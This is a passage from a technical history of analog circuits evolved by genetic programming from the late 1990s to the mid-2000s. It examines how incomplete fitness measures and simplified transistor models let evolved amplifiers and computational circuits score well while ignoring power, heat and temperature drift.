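The first correction of the squaring circuit made it eight times as accurate, which is impressive, but the last rounds are less so. An improvement of 0.27 mV is about as much as one base-emitter voltage falls when the transistor warms by an eighth of a degree, though the effect of that warming on the output could be larger or smaller, depending on the circuit. A real circuit also needs something to add the two outputs, and an ordinary operational amplifier can easily introduce an offset of a millivolt.

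The group also started from a cubic circuit that Cipriani and Takeshian patented in 2000, whose output current is roughly the cube of its input current. They simulated it from the patent's schematics and then evolved a correction, using a single 2 V supply to meet the patent's low-voltage requirement. The corrected circuit had an average error of 0.99 mV, 7.2 times better than the original, and was also more accurate than the original on various inputs that the search had not used.

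That is stronger evidence than a score on the test ramps alone, though the comparison is not quite fair to the patented circuit. The patent is titled "Compact cubic function generator", and the improved version is larger because it contains the whole original circuit plus a second one. The patent belongs to the chip maker Conexant, whose engineers presumably designed the circuit for the company's own transistors. It is unknown how much of the original 7.13 mV comes from simulating the design with other transistors.

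The second correction reduced the error to 0.92 mV on the test ramps, but the output had sharp spikes, which Streeter and colleagues took as a sign of instability. The circuit generally did no better than its predecessor on unseen inputs.

The same paper describes a similar failure that involved no transistors or device models. To test the method, the group evolved formulas for sin(x) and scored them at 100 points. Four rounds of correction reduced the average error from 4.6 millionths to 6.3 billionths. The fifth improved the score again, but when the group checked the formula between the 100 points, they found a large spike, and the true average error was about 350 times worse than before. The arithmetic was correct, but the score missed the spike because it covered only those 100 points.

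### Do these circuits fit the model or the transistor?

These circuits, like the amplifiers, used models of real parts, which rules out the crudest form of the suspicion that the search fitted the simulator's curve rather than a real transistor's. Real bipolar transistors also follow the exponential law closely over many factors of ten in current.

But the search saw that curve for one typical transistor, at one temperature. An imaginary squaring circuit shows how much this can hide. Give two transistors the same steady base voltage, let the input raise one base by v and lower the other by v, add their currents, and use two more transistors to subtract the current that flows at rest. What remains is

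$$I = I_0\left(e^{v/V_T} + e^{-v/V_T} - 2\right) \approx I_0\left(\frac{v}{V_T}\right)^2$$

where I_0 is the resting current of each transistor. For v up to 10 mV, the output is within 1.3% of a true square, and a slight change of scale brings every point within 1%. Resistors can shrink a larger input to that range. In a simulation at 27 °C this is an excellent squaring circuit. At 37 °C, with the base voltage unchanged, I_0 more than doubles and so, roughly, does the output.

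A translinear squaring circuit would barely change over the same 10 degrees. Both designs would get the same score at 27 °C, so selection would favor whichever was easier to find. Some of the evolved circuits may also cancel the effect of temperature, but the published errors don't show whether any do, because neither Koza's chapter nor the 2002 paper reports results at a second temperature, with varied transistor parameters or from a built circuit.

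The correction circuits are the most likely to be fragile. Streeter and colleagues say that the error curves have rather arbitrary shapes, and that an engineer would find it difficult or impossible to design a circuit for them. This is a reason to use genetic programming, as they argue, but it also means that no simple physical law underlies the target. The circuit has to build the shape from bends in the curves of many transistors, and the voltages at which those bends occur depend on V_T and I_S. If warming shifts the original circuit and its correction differently, the two no longer line up, and the correction can add error instead of removing it.

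The search could also get curvature from high current. Above about 67 mA in the Q2N3904 library model, the simulated transistor's current starts to fall below the exponential law and approaches a constant times the square root of what the law predicts. At 200 mA, the maximum for the real part, it already grows as roughly the 0.57th power of the ideal current. Real transistors deviate in a similar way, so the effect is realistic, but at 200 mA the real part would overheat with more than about 3 V across it. The papers don't indicate that any evolved square root circuit works this way, but a score with no penalty for current would have rewarded one that did.

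### When temperature was part of the task

The same group, Koza, Bennett and colleagues (1997), did evolve circuits with temperature in mind. Their journal paper on eight analog circuits includes a temperature sensor and a voltage reference, which should hold its output constant when conditions such as temperature change. They used the same method for all eight, changing mainly the number of inputs and outputs, the types of parts available and the fitness measure, which expressed the desired behavior as a number.

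Thermometers and voltage references both use the temperature-dependent terms that cause errors in a logarithm circuit. If two identical transistors run at currents in a ratio of eight to one, their base-emitter voltages differ by V_T ln 8, which is 53.8 mV at 300 K and rises by 0.18 mV per degree. The saturation current I_S cancels, so this difference is a good measure of temperature. To make a voltage reference, a designer can amplify the difference about 11 times and add it to an ordinary base-emitter voltage. The amplified difference rises by 2 mV per degree and the base-emitter voltage falls by the same amount, so the sum stays near 1.25 V.

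To capture the task, a fitness measure for either circuit has to compare outputs at several temperatures. SPICE can simulate these outputs, since it adjusts V_T and I_S whenever the user changes the temperature, even for a default transistor. It could therefore also have calculated how sensitive the computational circuits were to room temperature, but their fitness measure didn't include this. The reason was presumably computing time. Scoring every circuit at three temperatures would have roughly tripled the simulation work, and a run of 39 million candidates on 80 MHz processors already required a lot of computation. Testing only the finished circuit at two more temperatures would have added almost no computing time.

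Such a test would still keep all the transistors at the same temperature. It would expose the flaw in the imaginary squaring circuit, but not the error in a square root loop where one of the four transistors carries more current and so runs a few degrees hotter than the others.

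## 1998 to 2000: an 8-watt amplifier, and power enters the fitness measure

Testing every circuit at three temperatures roughly triples the simulation work, but checking its power adds almost none, because SPICE can report the figure as soon as it solves for the operating point. In the late 1990s, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center in California began to publish the power dissipation of its evolved amplifiers, including one figure of 8.17 W, and then to include power in the fitness measure.

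Lohn, Colombano and colleagues had good reason to care about power. In *Towards Evolving Electronic Circuits for Autonomous Space Applications*, they hoped to evolve controllers for space robots, such as a drill on a rover. The force on a drill bit changes quickly, which favors a fast analog controller. They list speed, size and power consumption as limits of existing controllers. For scale, the solar panel of Sojourner, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in 1997, produced about 16 W at noon.

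### An amplifier that rests at half an ampere

*Automated analog circuit synthesis using a linear representation* (Lohn and Colombano, 1998) had introduced a simpler way to build circuits than Koza's, and the group used it. A program is a list of instructions, each of which adds one part at the current point in the circuit. The part's other end connects to ground, the input, the output, the previous point, or a new point from which construction continues. Almost any list produces a valid circuit.

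The instruction connects a transistor's third terminal to a fixed place such as the positive supply. Resistors can't connect directly to the supply, so all the supply current enters through transistors. The search therefore couldn't put a resistor between the supply and a transistor, which is one of the simplest ways to limit current, although a resistor further along can also limit it.

For the amplifiers, each run evolved a population of 1,200 circuits for 5,000 generations, or 6 million simulations, about a tenth as many as Koza's group used for its 96 dB amplifier. In *A Parallel Genetic Algorithm for Automated Electronic Circuit Design*, Lohn, Colombano and colleagues report the best circuit from ten runs. It appeared in generation 3,635 and had a gain of 85.41 dB, or a factor of 18,642. A 1 MΩ feedback resistor and a 10 Ω source resistor limited the gain to 100,000, or 100 dB. The output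 rested at 5.44 V, and the circuit dissipated 8.17 W.

The load current accounts for nearly all of that power. The load was 10 Ω, so 5.44 V across it drives 0.544 A, and 0.544 A from a 15 V supply is 8.16 W. The remaining 0.01 W is about the size of the rounding error, so the rest of the circuit draws very little.

Most of the 0.544 A passes through one transistor, Q7, whose collector connects directly to the supply. The load resistor gives off about 3 W of the heat. Q7 has the remaining 9.56 V across it and gives off about 5 W, eight times the limit for a 2N3904. Its current is also more than twice that transistor's maximum.

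The supply has to provide 8 W even when the amplifier has no input signal. In the published test, a 1 µV input produced a wave of about 19 mV at the output, which delivers 17 µW to the load. A larger signal would make better use of the current but would not eliminate the idle draw.

A related, less demanding experiment accompanied the ten runs, with the maximum gain set at 120 dB. Its best amplifier reached only 74.53 dB, with an output bias of 3.64 V and a dissipation of 0.82 W. The load current was 36.4 mA, so the load must have been 100 Ω. Most of the difference in power between the two amplifiers therefore comes from the load, because a 100 Ω load at 5.44 V would have drawn 54 mA instead of 544 mA.

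Lohn and colleagues traced the currents in the smaller amplifier and found that a transistor called Q8 receives 36.4 mA at its base, of which 18.1 mA leaves through the emitter and 18.3 mA through the collector. In an NPN transistor that amplifies normally, current flows into the collector. Q8 is working as two diodes, and people seldom check transistor models for that use. Four other transistors carry almost no current. Lohn and colleagues call their purpose unclear and add that evolved designs often contain such parts.

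### The transistor model was probably a good one

Neither paper's text names the transistor model, but Q7's published base current shows that the model included the loss of current gain at high currents. The base current was 13 mA, which corresponds to a gain of about 41. A default transistor has a gain of 100 at any current, so its base would have needed only 5.4 mA.

The Q2N3904 library model that Koza's group used fits very well. At a collector current of 0.53 A and 9.56 V across the transistor, its equations give a base current of 12.9 to 13.0 mA. The NASA group probably used this model, though another could give the same figure by coincidence.

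If so, the 8-watt amplifier is a clear case of a fitness measure leaving out a quantity that matters, here power. SPICE calculated the current correctly from a fitted model, even allowing for the transistor's weakness at high current. It also reported the power, and the group printed that figure in its paper. The simulation's only error was that it left out Q7's failure.

### Four objectives, three penalties

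The parallel algorithm paper lists gain, linearity, output bias and power dissipation as the amplifier's four objectives. But the fitness measure it describes adds up only three penalties, for gain, bias and linearity. Perhaps the program included power and the description omits it, or the group measured power only afterwards.

In a simple sum, power would have affected fitness as little as bias did in Koza's 96 dB run. The gain penalty was 81,358 points. At one point per volt of bias and one point per watt of power, eliminating both entirely would have lowered the total penalty by as much as raising the gain by 0.006 dB.

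Lohn and colleagues say they calculated fitness in a similar way to Koza's group, and they also chose a target gain that the search never reached.

### "Electrically well behaved"

The group nevertheless concluded that its circuits could be built. In the abstract of their journal paper *A circuit representation technique for automated circuit design*, which covers three filters and two amplifiers, Lohn and Colombano (1999) acknowledge that the circuits exist only as software models, but write that detailed examinations suggest they are "electrically well behaved" and therefore suitable for physical implementation. The group repeats the judgement in the parallel algorithm paper, a page after the figure of 8.17 W.

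It is right in the sense that the simulated output is a clean, inverted copy of the input, and the gain is flat up to a bandwidth of 282.8 kHz. Nothing in the published curves suggests that the circuit is close to failing. Someone could also build a version with a power transistor on a heat sink and a load resistor rated for 5 W. But that would not be quite the evolved circuit, because a different transistor needs a different base voltage and current, which would upset the balance of such a high-gain circuit.

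The wide bandwidth also suggests that the amplifier would be unstable. The gain multiplied by the bandwidth is 5.3 GHz, about 70 times the figure for Koza's amplifiers. With the heavy feedback that users normally add to an operational amplifier, the loop would still have gain at frequencies where small transistors respond too late, and the amplifier would almost certainly oscillate. Commercial operational amplifiers usually include a capacitor that lowers the bandwidth to prevent this. The NASA search scored circuits only on steady voltages, so adding such a capacitor would not have improved a circuit's score.

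Lohn and colleagues overstated their result when they called the 85 dB amplifier "suitable for physical implementation", but they knew that their fitness measure was incomplete. In the same discussion, they write that engineers judge a practical amplifier by a dozen or so specifications, and that matching human designs will require more constraints in the fitness function. Koza's group later tried a measure with 16 elements.

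Three researchers in Brazil were already studying both whether evolved circuits were practical to build and how much power they used. In *Analog circuits evolution in extrinsic and intrinsic modes*, Zebulum, Pacheco and Vellasco (1998) evolved amplifiers in a simulator and oscillators on a programmable analog chip, and asked whether the simulated circuits could be built. That August they presented *A multi-objective optimisation methodology applied to the synthesis of low-power operational amplifiers* (Zebulum, Pacheco and Vellasco, 1998), whose title indicates that low power was one of several design goals. *Synthesis of CMOS operational amplifiers through Genetic Algorithms* (Zebulum, Pacheco and Vellasco, 1998) followed a month later. *Multiobjective Optimization Techniques* (Jonathan, Pacheco and colleagues, 2000), written with a fourth author, applied a method for balancing several objectives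 to OTAs, amplifiers whose output is a current.

### A watt, a volt and 60 decibels

By 1999, the NASA group had put power into the score as well. The space applications paper includes an experiment with four targets: a gain of at least 60 dB, an output bias of at most 1 V, a power dissipation of at most 1 W, and a linearity error of at most 10. The program simulated each amplifier at five input voltages and took the gain m as the slope between the two end points. The linearity error was

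$$|m - m_l| + |m - m_r|$$

where m_l and m_r are the slopes of the leftmost and rightmost segments. At a gain of 1,000, an error of 10 is 1% of the gain.

The basic fitness measure scaled the shortfalls from the four targets so that decibels, volts and watts could be sensibly combined, then added them up. This removes the flaw that made bias worthless in the earlier sums. Lohn and colleagues chose the targets from their previous work as a moderately difficult task that they knew was solvable.

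They wanted to find out whether a search does better if the targets start easy and get harder, and compared four schedules:

- The static schedule used the final targets throughout.
- The fixed schedule began at 1 dB, 10 V, 10 W and a linearity error of 1,000, and moved to the final targets in 100 equal steps, one every 50 generations.
- The adaptive schedule used the same steps, but moved on only when at least one circuit met the current targets.
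- The coevolving schedule bred a second population, made up of 600 sets of targets, alongside the circuits.

In the coevolving schedule, a circuit earned credit for every set of targets that it met in full, but it shared the credit with all the other circuits that met the same set. The score of circuit i before scaling was

$$s_i = \sum_{j\ \text{met by}\ i} \frac{1}{n_j}$$

where n_j is the number of circuits that met set j. A set of targets scored best if exactly one circuit met it and worst if none did, so selection favored targets at the edge of what the circuits could do. The extra population needed no extra simulations, because the program only had to compare each circuit's four measurements with the lists of targets.

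The group ran each schedule 25 times, with 600 circuits and up to 5,000 generations per run. Matching runs started from identical random populations. The table gives the averages for the best circuit of each run.

| Schedule | Gain | Output bias | Power | Targets met, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 44.47 dB | 0.35 V | 0.69 W | 2.12 |
| Fixed | 47.59 dB | 0.64 V | 1.21 W | 1.48 |
| Adaptive | 54.13 dB | 1.23 V | 1.96 W | 1.16 |
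| Coevolving | 46.7 dB | 0.15 V | 0.41 W | about 2.0 |
| Final targets | 60 dB or more | 1 V or less | 1 W or less | 4 |

No schedule reached 60 dB on average. According to the paper, one of the 25 coevolving runs found a circuit that met all four targets. Koza's group had reached 60 dB with a bias of 0.2 V in 1996, but that run simulated about 70 million circuits, compared with at most 3 million here, and had no limit on power.

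### The bare wire

Lohn and colleagues point out that a single wire from input to output would do very well on three of the four targets but would provide no gain. Its output is zero when the input is zero, it draws no power from the supply, and it is perfectly linear.

A search with several equally weighted goals can therefore get stuck on the wire. Suppose each error is the amount by which a circuit misses a target, divided by that target. The wire has 0 dB of gain against a target of 60 dB, so its gain error is 60/60, or 1, and it has no other errors. If a mutation then produces an amplifier with 10 dB of gain that draws 3 W, the gain error falls to 0.83, but the amplifier exceeds the 1 W power target by 2 W, which adds 2 for a total of 2.83. The search discards the amplifier and keeps the wire, even though the amplifier is the better starting point for further evolution.

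The experiment required at least ten parts in a circuit, so a literal wire wasn't eligible. Ten resistors would do just as well.

Shared credit can solve this problem. If 599 of the 600 circuits are such resistor networks and all of them meet the same 100 sets of targets, each network scores 100/599, or about 0.17. Those sets all have a strict power limit and require hardly any gain. If the crude amplifier meets one set that no other circuit does, it scores 1 and becomes the best circuit in the population.

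Within a few generations, the coevolving targets seem to have required less gain, which was hard to provide, and set stricter limits on bias, power and linearity, which were easy to meet. As the gain rose later, the limits on power and linearity apparently loosened, most of all between about generations 1,000 and 2,000. The paper's closing discussion gives a different order, however, with gain coming first and the other requirements relaxed early on.

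The static schedule should have been the most exposed to the trap, but its best circuits averaged 44 dB, so most of those runs must have found real amplifiers.

### What the averages reward

Lohn and colleagues compared the schedules by the number of targets met. The static and coevolving schedules met significantly more targets than the other two, and a t-test found no significant difference between static and coevolving. Counting targets is a poor way to rank amplifiers, because a wire meets three of the four, more than the average for any schedule in the table.

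The average coevolved circuit had more gain than the average static one, less than half the bias, and 40% less power. Static runs met slightly more targets only because the count doesn't reflect the margin by which a circuit passes or fails.

The group suggests that the fixed and adaptive schedules did poorly because their steps were somewhat arbitrary and because changing the fitness function partway can throw a search off a promising path. The power limits offer a simpler, partial explanation. Under the fixed schedule, a circuit could draw 2 W without penalty until about generation 4,400, which left only the last 600 generations to find one that drew less power.

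Nine-tenths of the way through its steps, the adaptive schedule demanded 54.1 dB and allowed 1.9 W. Over 25 runs, the final circuits averaged 54.13 dB and dissipated an average of 1.96 W. These averages may hide large differences between runs, but they suggest that the searches stalled near that step, with circuits using all the power they were allowed.

Even the strictest of these limits applied to the whole circuit rather than to each part. An amplifier that dissipated 0.9 W in a single 2N3904 would have met the 1 W target but overheated the transistor. The average coevolved circuit dissipated 0.41 W in total, which one 2N3904 can handle in a room at 25 °C, so it would have been safe, but no term in the score limited the power in each transistor.

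## Around 2002: current-flow analysis and CMOS process models

An evolved amplifier can meet a limit on total power and still contain transistors that carry no current, or transistors in branches that can't supply the current they were sized for. Human designers usually catch both mistakes by tracing the current from the positive supply to ground before they simulate anything. In the early 2000s, Thanwa Sripramong and Christofer Toumazou combined genetic programming with an automatic method they called current-flow analysis.

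Sripramong's thesis at Imperial College London, *The evolution of analogue CMOS circuits using genetic programming*, is dated 2001 in Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Thanwa Sripramong*. A journal paper followed in November 2002. The circuits were CMOS amplifiers, which combine two kinds of MOS transistor. N-channel transistors draw current toward ground, and p-channel transistors supply it from the positive side.

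### Rules for circuits that nobody has seen before

In *The invention of CMOS amplifiers using genetic programming and current-flow analysis*, Sripramong and Toumazou (2002) use genetic programming to build new topologies from primitive devices and basic building blocks. They screen and correct the resulting circuits with current-flow analysis, which uses design rules that don't depend on topology.

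That independence is unusual, because most earlier programs with built-in design knowledge tied it to particular circuits. Parish (2010), in *Behavioural Synthesis of Analogue Integrated Circuits*, a University of Birmingham thesis, describes one such program, OASYS. It picks one of several stored topologies, breaks it into smaller blocks, and uses rules written for each block to size the transistors and check the result. If a check fails, it tries to redesign the block. Such rules don't help when a search produces a new circuit, because nobody has written any for its parts. A rule about current still applies, because in every circuit the current flowing into a connection point must equal the current flowing out.

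Parish says current-flow analysis makes isolated and redundant components easy to identify, and the system can then prune or correct them. He doesn't list the rules, but basic circuit theory suggests what some of them might be. A transistor can't amplify if its drain connects only to a capacitor, because no steady current can reach it. If a gate has no path to any steady voltage, its operating point is undefined, and SPICE may fail to solve the circuit. A transistor whose drain and source connect to the same point adds only capacitance. A program can find all three faults from the parts list without solving any equations.

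Such a check takes far less computation than a simulation. It probably saves the most time near the start of a run, when most circuits are bad. In Koza's runs, SPICE couldn't solve most of the random circuits in the first generation. Parish likewise describes the analysis as a way to prune poor solutions early on.

### An illustration: 100 microamperes against 50

Some faults involve sizes as well as connections. The following case is an illustration and doesn't come from the 2002 paper.

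An n-channel transistor has its width and gate voltage set so that it would sink 100 µA in saturation, with an overdrive of 0.2 V. A current source delivers 50 µA from the positive supply to the transistor's drain, which is the output.

The transistor and the source are in series, so they have to carry the same current, and the source fixes it at 50 µA. In saturation, the transistor would draw twice as much. It briefly does so by discharging the output, which lowers the output voltage until the transistor has left saturation and passes only 50 µA. In this region, the square law gives way to

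$$\frac{I_D}{I_{sat}} = 2x - x^2, \qquad x = \frac{V_{DS}}{V_{GS}-V_t}$$

where I_sat is the current in saturation. For half the saturation current, x is 0.29, so the output rests at 59 mV. The transistor now behaves like a resistor of about 1.4 kΩ. The gain is x/(1 − x), or 0.41, which means that the stage makes signals smaller.

The table compares this stage with three versions in which the currents match. The comparison assumes a 3.3 V supply, no load, and an Early voltage of 10 V for both the transistor and the source.

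| Stage | Current | Gain | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor sized for 100 µA, source of 50 µA | 50 µA | 0.41 (−8 dB) | 0.17 mW |
| Transistor at half the width | 50 µA | 50 (34 dB) | 0.17 mW |
| Original transistor, source doubled | 100 µA | 50 (34 dB) | 0.33 mW |
| 1,000 copies of the half-width stage in parallel | 50 mA | 50 (34 dB) | 165 mW |

Halving the transistor's size and doubling the current source restore the gain equally well, but doubling the source also doubles the supply current. A rule that only compares currents doesn't distinguish between the two fixes. It also accepts the 1,000 parallel copies, because 50 mA flows both in and out.

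### Correcting a circuit instead of discarding it

SPICE would calculate the gain of 0.41 correctly, and a search would then discard the circuit. The rule makes that simulation unnecessary. If the program can also correct the circuit, the rule keeps the search from discarding a good topology because of one wrong transistor width.

This can make a large difference to a search. With the figures above, both devices stay in saturation only if the transistor's nominal current, before the Early voltage raises it, is between about 39 and 64 µA. A search that chose widths at random over a thousandfold range, evenly on a logarithmic scale, would meet this condition about 7% of the time. If an amplifier had four independent branches like this, all four would meet it about once in 36,000 attempts.

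The real odds are better than that, because selection can improve one branch at a time and feedback can adjust some currents automatically. It also helps if the search can insert complete building blocks, such as current mirrors, so that it doesn't have to discover the matching by chance. In a current mirror, two transistors share a gate voltage, so one copies the other's current in proportion to their widths.

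Parish says that pruning and correction perhaps go against the spirit of genetic algorithms, but that circuits with extraneous or badly connected components tend to proliferate. The objection has some force, because an unconnected transistor does no harm to a simulated circuit, and a later mutation might connect it and make it useful. But an unused transistor takes up space on a chip and slows SPICE down in simulation. Such parts easily survive when nothing removes them, as did four transistors in NASA's evolved amplifier that carried almost no current.

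Correction raises another problem, because genetic programming breeds programs rather than circuits. If the system repairs only the circuit, the program passes the mistake on to its offspring. Writing the repair back into the program avoids this but is harder, since one instruction may affect several parts of the circuit. Parish writes that the system prunes and corrects the population, which suggests that at least some repairs were passed on.

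The rules can also be too strict. Designers sometimes deliberately keep a MOS transistor out of saturation, for instance to use it as a resistor in series with the capacitor that stabilizes an operational amplifier. A rule that every transistor must be in saturation would reject this sound circuit along with the useless stage in the table.

### What the amplifiers were like

Parish divides Sripramong's results into two sets. In the first, the topology was largely unconstrained, and the amplifiers were generally very big, like Koza's, but had few or no redundant components. In the second, the starting circuit contained common parts of an operational amplifier, and the results were much closer to those of Zebulum, whose system optimized amplifiers with a human-designed topology. The search could also use an instruction that inserted an embryonic gain stage.

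The first set suggests that current-flow analysis can be used to remove parts that do nothing, but less easily to find parts that do something unnecessary. Suppose an evolved amplifier has five gain stages where two would do. Each stage has a matched source and a complete current path, so all five pass the analysis, and each adds to the supply current.

Parish reports that the circuits met their specifications, and he ranks Zebulum's and Sripramong's results above Koza's as the most likely to be useful in a real application. His comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of current-flow analysis. Zebulum's circuits also did well without it, because they started from a human topology, and both systems had fitness measures that covered many properties of an operational amplifier, including power dissipation, output offset and gain-bandwidth product. The most informative test would compare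 Sripramong's runs with and without the analysis, using the same fitness measure and starting circuit. In the abstract of their paper, Sripramong and Toumazou claim "a promising improvement" that makes automated design with genetic programming a lot more practical, but they give no figures there for gain, power or run time.

Power had to be in the fitness measure because several of the other terms reward higher current. Gain-bandwidth product is the frequency at which an amplifier's gain would fall to 1 if it kept dropping at its usual rate. For the half-width stage in the table, with a 5 pF load, it is 16 MHz. Parish also mentions slew rate, the fastest rate at which the output can change. It equals the available current divided by the load capacitance, which is 10 V per microsecond here. By the simple equations, ten copies in parallel would multiply both figures by ten while drawing ten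 times the current, so a fitness measure that included speed but not power would always favor the ten copies.

A current check has an advantage over a penalty for total power because it covers individual branches. A program could in principle apply a limit to each transistor in the same step, which the NASA group's fitness measure didn't do. Sripramong and Toumazou's rules may have included such a limit, but neither their abstract nor Parish's summary mentions one.

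### What a process model adds to the square law

Parish uses the AND gate to explain why analog design is harder to automate than digital design. An AND gate on the Intel 4004, a processor from 1971, does the same job as one on a modern processor, although the transistors are very different in size and speed. Digital designers can therefore mostly ignore the physics of the transistor, but analog designers can't, because the gain of a stage depends on the transistors a particular factory makes.

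A process model supplies this information. Engineers at the foundry that makes the chips build test transistors of many widths and lengths, measure their currents and capacitances at many voltages and temperatures, and adjust the parameters of a standard set of equations until the equations match the measurements. By 2002, many foundries provided their models in a format called BSIM3, from the University of California, Berkeley, which has well over a hundred parameters, compared with a handful in the square law.

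Parish lists PSPICE, a commercial version of SPICE, as the simulator for Sripramong's system. PSPICE accepts both default and process transistor models, so we can't tell from the simulator alone which kind the system used. The choice of model matters a great deal for any circuit that a search produces.

The Early voltage represents **output conductance**. If the source and transistor of the half-width stage both had the default, infinite Early voltage, the main limit on the gain would be a tiny conductance that SPICE adds to keep its equations solvable. The simulated gain would be more than 160 dB, instead of 34 dB. But the currents would have to match almost perfectly, because a difference of a few picoamperes would drive the output to one end of its range.

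Finite output conductance makes a circuit less sensitive to such mismatches, so it also changes which circuits a current rule should reject. Suppose the 100 µA transistor and 50 µA source from the earlier example both have the minimum length of a 0.18 µm process, with Early voltages of 0.9 V, and the supply is 1.8 V. The simple formula now puts the output at 0.3 V, which keeps the transistor just inside saturation, and the gain is 18 dB, compared with 19 dB for the matched version. Both devices carry 133 µA, more than either nominal value. A rule based on nominal currents would underestimate this stage's power and reject it, even though it works almost as well as the matched version. The straight-line Early formula is crude over such a wide voltage range, which is another reason to use a fitted model.

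**Short-channel effects.** Under the square law, doubling the overdrive quadruples the current. In a short transistor, the electrons reach a maximum speed when the voltage along the channel is high, so the current rises much more slowly with overdrive. For a transistor 100 µm wide and 0.35 µm long, with 3.3 V on its gate, the square law with typical parameters gives about 190 mA, but a real one passes about 55 mA.

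The threshold voltage also falls as the drain voltage rises, especially in a short transistor, and it changes with the channel length. Even in long transistors, it depends on the voltage between the source and the silicon underneath. Raising the source by 1 V typically adds about 0.2 V to the threshold. The default parameters of the simplest MOS model in SPICE leave this effect out. In a stack of transistors with overdrives of 0.2 V, a 0.2 V shift is enough to turn one off.

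The square law gives zero current below the threshold voltage, whereas the current in a real transistor falls roughly tenfold for every 70 to 100 mV below it. This difference affects amplification as well as leakage. The ratio of transconductance to current measures how much amplification a designer gets for a given current. Under the square law, this ratio is 2 divided by the overdrive, so it can grow without limit if the transistor is wide enough and the overdrive small enough. In a real transistor, it stops rising at about 28 per volt at room temperature.

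This limit matters particularly for a search that has to save power. Suppose the search puts 1 µA through a transistor whose width is 1,000 times its length. In the square law, with typical parameters, the overdrive is only 3.4 mV and the ratio of transconductance to current is 583 per volt. The simulator therefore overestimates the transconductance by a factor of about 21, or 26 dB. A penalty on current would lead the search toward this error, so adding one here without improving the model would make the simulation less realistic.

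A process model includes the capacitance of the gate, of its overlap with the source and drain, and of the junctions underneath, all of which grow with the width of the transistor. If each copy of the half-width stage adds 0.13 pF at the output, ten copies with a 5 pF load have a gain-bandwidth product of about 126 MHz, and 1,000 copies have about 590 MHz. Without the added capacitance, the 1,000 copies would reach 16 GHz. A search that scores only speed still benefits from adding current, but each added milliampere improves the speed less.

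The fitted parameters are reliable only in or near the range the foundry measured. If the shortest test transistor was 0.35 µm long, the equations will still give a current for a 0.1 µm transistor, but nobody has checked that value. A human designer would rarely use such a transistor, but a search program may find its best scores outside the measured range unless it has explicit limits on width, length and voltage.

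### Accurate current is still free current

A process model repairs an invalid device model, but the fitness measure can ignore an accurate current as easily as an inaccurate one.

Under the process model, one transistor passes 55 mA, less than a third of the current that the square law predicted. From a 3.3 V supply, that still amounts to 0.18 W in a transistor narrower than a grain of sand, and a search without a term for power does not penalize it.

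Parallel copies of a transistor are also simulated accurately, because each copy has the same voltages as the original and stays within the range of the model, but the supply current grows with the number of copies. A foundry's documents specify limits on the current in a metal wire and the voltage across a gate, but these are usually separate from the transistor equations that SPICE solves.

### Starting with a simpler transistor on purpose

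Nobuo Fujii, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, and his colleague Naoyuki Unno used a simplified transistor model while searching for a topology, then brought in real transistors afterwards. The more obvious remedy for evolved circuits that exploit an unrealistic model is to use a better model throughout the search.

*Automated Design of Analog Circuits Starting with Idealized Elements* (Unno and Fujii, 2006) describes a method in which a genetic algorithm first evolves both the connections and the transconductances of idealized elements. The program then replaces these elements with MOS transistors. Unno and Fujii demonstrated the method on a trans-impedance amplifier, which turns an input current into an output voltage, and on a cubing circuit. In benchmark tests, their program was more than ten times faster than one that didn't use idealized elements.

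In a 2009 conference talk, *Fully automated design of analog circuits using genetic operation*, Fujii compares this with how skilled designers work. The designers first sketch a circuit in which every transistor is a simple ideal device, such as a voltage-controlled current source, and then substitute practical transistors.

The simplification removes a large part of the search. An ideal voltage-controlled current source produces a current proportional to its control voltage, whatever the steady voltages around it are. It has no threshold and can't leave saturation, so the search doesn't have to find an operating point and a signal path at the same time. If all the elements are linear, the simulator can also solve the circuit in one pass, without the repeated approximations that transistors require. (The cubing circuit must have used something more complicated, since no combination of linear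 elements can produce a cube. A bare square law would be enough.)

Other researchers had also traded accuracy for speed. Parish describes ASTRX/OBLX, a program that approximates a circuit's frequency response with a simpler function instead of running a full AC analysis. But the user has to supply the topology, which Fujii's method has to find.

Unno and Fujii (2007), in *Automated Design of Analog Circuits Accelerated by Use of Simplified MOS Model*, combined a simplified transistor model with the reuse of genetic operations. When a change improves a circuit, the program stores the change and tries it again later. Fujii reported in his talk that the two techniques together raised the success rate to almost 100%. The NASA group's schedules had a much lower success rate on their four targets, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

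Fujii also acknowledged that the circuits were sometimes "quite complicated" with "many strange structures", and that the calculation took a long time. He blamed the lack of design knowledge, so he restricted the search to circuits with reasonable current and signal flows.

The restriction on current particularly suits this method because an ideal current source whose only load is a capacitor can still amplify an alternating signal, whereas a MOS transistor in the same position has no steady current and doesn't work. Without the restriction, the first stage could produce excellent topologies that have no possible operating point in the second. Fujii's remedy has a similar purpose to Sripramong and Toumazou's, but he built the requirement into the structures available to the search, while they screened and corrected circuits. The requirement for a sensible signal flow excludes circuits that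 a current check alone would accept, such as a matched source and transistor between the supplies that carry a consistent current without touching the signal.

The program re-optimizes the transistors after the substitution, so the final performance figures don't come from the first stage's false model. A circuit that amplifies only because the ideal element has no threshold will fail once MOS transistors replace that element, and the user will find out before building anything. Koza's runs, by contrast, used the same transistor model to guide the search and to compute the final score.

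The search in the simplified first stage may still settle on a topology that needs far too much power, because it can choose the transconductances of ideal elements freely, while a real transistor needs current to provide them. At an overdrive of 0.2 V, 1 mS takes 100 µA, and 100 mS takes 10 mA. Limiting or penalizing the total transconductance in the first stage could prevent this, and would be easy to add because the required current is roughly proportional to the transconductance at a given overdrive.

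The ideal element can also hide the benefit of a useful addition to the circuit. Designers often place a second transistor, called a cascode, on top of the first to shield it from changes in the output voltage. With an Early voltage of 10 V and an overdrive of 0.2 V, this raises the output resistance about a hundredfold. An ideal current source already has infinite output resistance, so a cascode would improve nothing in the first stage, and the search would not favor it. The second stage, as Fujii describes it, optimizes the parameters of the transistors, so it couldn't add the missing one. Giving each idealized element a finite output resistance would let the search detect the benefit, and would add only one number to the model.

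## 2004 and 2005: the critiques from inside the field and from industry

Sripramong and Toumazou put design knowledge into the search in 2002. Koza's group decided to do the same in 2004 and, in explaining why, listed what its earlier runs had left out.

In 2004, eight years after their group's first evolved amplifiers, Koza, Jones and colleagues wrote in the chapter *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* that none of their previous runs had removed "egregiously flawed circuits" from the population. Their examples were circuits that drew enormous amounts of current and circuits with no connection to the input, the output or the power supply.

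### Clean hands

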